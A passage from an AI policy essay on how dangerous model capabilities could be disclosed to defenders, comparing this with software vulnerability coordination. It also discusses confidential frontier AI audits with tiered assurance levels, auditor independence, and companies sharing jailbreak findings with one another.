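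The first case fits software security well, because the same ability that threatens defenders can find the flaws they need to patch. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview two years later, but it chose the recipients itself. A government coordinator could have warned organisations that had no business relationship with Anthropic.

The comparison does not hold for biology, because no vendor can remove the ability to design pathogens from a tool people have already downloaded. Defenders have to protect everything the ability could be used against.

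This also makes it hard to decide when the private period should end. A software coordinator can publish once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed, but no comparable event shows that society is ready for a new ability. The period could reasonably end when other models catch up. Suppose a developer reports a hacking ability two months before release, and open-weight models match it four months after. Defenders then have six months, which may be enough for hacking but is too short for most defences against a pathogen.

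If the coordinator kept the existence of the ability secret, hospitals and small companies outside its network would lose time to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues intended their system as a minimum that allows other kinds of sharing, so a developer could still publish a score.

Many of the experts interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies might then report everything to avoid blame for leaving something out, which would bury the important reports. Or they might report too little if they weren't sure the law protected them. Software coordinators have common ways to rate the severity of a flaw, and the proposal called for something similar for AI.

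Part of the plan was to strengthen a reporting system that President Biden had created by executive order in 2023, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials at the US government's testing centre can still learn of a model's new ability before release, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the officials warn the people who need to know.

### Audits and sharing between companies

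A confidential audit lets outsiders rely on a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a company's internal records, computing use and staff decisions as well as its models. The company's executives and board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

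Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance so that readers know how much trust an audit deserves. The first matches the best practice of early 2026, when auditors still relied heavily on what the company told them. At the second, which they recommend that leading companies reach soon, auditors see more private information and depend less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

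An audit works well for evidence that a company wants to keep from its rivals. METR could vouch for its conclusion about AI research at Anthropic after seeing data that Anthropic would not have sent to another developer. But Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor who works for several companies might accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises and splitting duties between staff.

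Companies can also share findings directly, as members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to do in 2025. If one developer finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, each company needs the jailbreak's wording to fix its own model, and an auditor's verdict wouldn't help. Sharing works much less well for research methods, which developers want to keep from one another.

Sharing between companies also doesn't let outsiders check their claims, and all the members might prefer to keep an embarrassing weakness to themselves. An auditor can establish that a company's account is honest, but doesn't necessarily warn anyone else who faces the same danger. The auditor may also hesitate to criticise a paying client. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want a separate body that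 supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.
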